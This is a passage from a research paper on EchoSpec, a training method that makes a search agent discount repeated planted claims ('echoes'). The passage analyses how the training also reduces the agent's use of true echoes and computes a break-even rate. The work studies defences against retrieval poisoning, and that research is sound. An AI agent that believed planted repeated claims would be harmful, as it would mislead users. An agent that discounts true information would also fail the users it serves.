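When Qwen3-32B wrote the eight true echoes, the trained EchoSpec agent answered 44.2% of questions correctly, compared with 51.7% for the untrained model. When Phi-4 wrote them, the trained agent scored slightly higher than the untrained model, 43.3% to 42.5%. At first sight, the agent distrusts true claims only when the familiar generator, Qwen3-32B, writes them.

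That comparison leaves out the trained agent's head start, because it already answered more questions correctly without echoes. A fairer measure is the net share of the remaining questions that the true echoes helped each agent get right:

| Echoes written by | Agent | Correct, no echoes | Correct, eight true echoes | Share of remaining questions gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Untrained | 16.6% | 51.7% | 42% |
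| Qwen3-32B | Trained | 25.9% | 44.2% | 25% |
| Phi-4 | Untrained | 18.8% | 42.5% | 29% |
| Phi-4 | Trained | 28.6% | 43.3% | 21% |

By this measure, training made the agent discount true claims from both writers. The share fell by about two-fifths for Qwen3-32B and about three-tenths for Phi-4. Together with the results for false echoes, this suggests that the agent recognises echoes as a type of page, especially when the style is familiar, and gives them less weight whether they are true or false.

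The trainer wanted some of this caution, because a page that states a claim without support gives little reason to believe it, even when the claim turns out to be true. The table shows that the agent still uses such pages.

Whether the caution is worth its cost depends on how often repeated claims are true. Suppose every question comes with eight echoes of a claim that is true with probability q. On Qwen3-32B's pages, the trained agent answers 17.9% correctly when the claim is false and 44.2% when it is true. The corresponding figures for the untrained model are 4.3% and 51.7%. The two do equally well when

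17.9 + 26.3q = 4.3 + 47.4q

which gives q = 0.64. If more than 64% of repeated claims are true, the untrained model gets more answers right. On Phi-4's pages the trained agent is ahead at every value of q. Against the Search-R1 agent, which almost never abstains, the break-even point is about 40% on Qwen3-32B's pages and 50% on Phi-4's.

The calculation understates the value of caution because it treats an abstention as no better than a wrong answer. The calculation still matters for deployment, because on many ordinary subjects most widely repeated claims are probably true. A developer who expects agents to search mainly on such subjects should want fewer false echoes in training than EchoSpec used, or a filter that operators can switch on for subjects where people have a motive to plant false claims.
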